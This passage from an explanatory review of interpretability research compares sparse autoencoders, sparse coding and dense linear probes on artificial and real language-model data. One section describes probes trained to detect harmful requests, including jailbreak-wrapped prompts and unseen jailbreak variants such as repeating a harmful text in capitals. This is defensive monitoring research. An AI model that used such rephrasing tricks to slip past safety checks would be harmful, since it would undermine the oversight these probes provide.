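The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. In the abstract of the published conference version, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failures to the encoder and state that solving for each activation "substantially improves" performance on new combinations, even with an autoencoder's directions. In the revised version, they conclude nearly the opposite, though one appendix still describes consistent gains from replacing the encoder. In the three-feature example, a larger encoder reconstructed the training combinations almost perfectly but encoded every example of the new combination as one of the training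 combinations. So the encoder can fail too, and how much each fault matters may depend on scale.

Scarce data may also explain why sparse coding itself failed to learn the directions at larger sizes. With 100 features, increasing the number of training examples from 100 to 1,000 raised sparse coding's correlation with the true features from about 0.5 to 0.98. Barin-Pacela and colleagues didn't report a similar test with thousands of features, for which 5,000 examples are very few. More data didn't help the autoencoders even with 100 features, so scarce data can't fully explain their failure.

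### Dense probes on real text

Researchers call an ordinary linear probe dense to distinguish it from a sparse probe, which uses only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. On real language models, most evidence suggests that dense probes generalise better, even though sparse probes have fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with probes on raw activations across 113 classification datasets, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. The sparse autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the classes. The probes on raw activations used logistic regression and four other standard classifiers.

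Most of the comparisons simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data, to test whether adding sparse probes to the options improved the test result. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUROC would have fallen slightly.

They then tried four conditions in which they expected sparse probes to help:

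| Condition | What changed | Result for sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average improvement |
| Wrong labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average improvement over logistic regression |
| Changed texts | 8 datasets with, for example, translated text or altered names | often worse than logistic regression |

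A sparse probe can fail when text is translated, as one of the changed datasets shows. A single autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

In a more demanding test in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect requests with harmful intent, including those wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The training data also contained hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, two unseen jailbreaks and two unseen ways of turning a harmful text into a harmless request, such as asking the model to repeat it in capitals.

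The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary held-out data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. A probe on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on ordinary held-out data but clearly worse out of distribution.

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on ordinary test data, but 0.048 lower out of distribution. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

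However, sparse autoencoders may have contributed to the near-perfect score. The team looked at which autoencoder features separated the classes and noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. A dense probe trained on the original data might have learned to detect question marks, and would then have generalised worse.

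Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes can also expose such problems. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, an autoencoder feature for punctuation separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. When the researchers ran the logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have revealed the same shortcut.

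The second case was CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. An autoencoder feature and logistic regression both marked as ungrammatical some sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, and many of these do look ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, probably because a classifier with thousands of weights can learn labelling errors that a single feature can't. The models' vote can also be wrong, so 25% may overstate the error rate in the labels.

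### How both sets of results can hold

The experiments on real text test whether a probe can read one chosen property, while the bounds concern reading every feature in every combination. A dense probe for harmful intent can therefore succeed in a model where linear probes for all the other features would fail. Its success doesn't show that the model avoids superposition, nor does the failure of a sparse autoencoder show that the theory of superposition is wrong.

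The artificial data also had few dimensions per active feature. In one of the main settings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues stored 100 features in 47 dimensions with 10 active at a time, or 4.7 dimensions per active feature. A model with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features would have about 41, and much less interference. Nobody knows how many features are active in a real model, so we can't yet say which setting is more realistic.

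We also don't know whether the changed texts contained combinations of features that would mislead a dense probe. Even a new kind of jailbreak may activate features that interfere with "harmful intent" in much the same way as those in the training data. In the artificial data, by contrast, every test example paired feature 1 with features that had never appeared with it in training.

Models probably also benefit from keeping important features easy to read. Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to a linear probe with an added constant and an increasing activation function, which is equivalent to a single neuron in the next layer. If a linear probe can't reliably detect an on-off feature, neither can one such neuron. Training may therefore store widely used features with little interference, and these are likely to include many of the properties that researchers probe.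 Several neurons or layers together could still recover a feature that no single neuron can, a case they leave open.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried sparse coding on two real models, using eight text-classification datasets. They trained a classifier on the raw activations, on the features of a sparse autoencoder, and on features from sparse coding with learned directions. The table gives average accuracy.

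| Model | Raw activations | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

In Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 1.2 percentage points on average, so how one learns and applies the directions seems to matter in real models too. The experiment also shows that solving for a sparse code for each activation is practical with 16,384 learned directions. Sparse coding's advantage over raw activations is much weaker evidence, because it was 0.17 points in both models, or about 14 of 8,000 test examples for Pythia-70M.

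Neither test held out combinations of features, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues knew of no public benchmark that does this for natural text. The small gains therefore don't show whether dense probes on real models fail on new combinations as they do in the artificial data.
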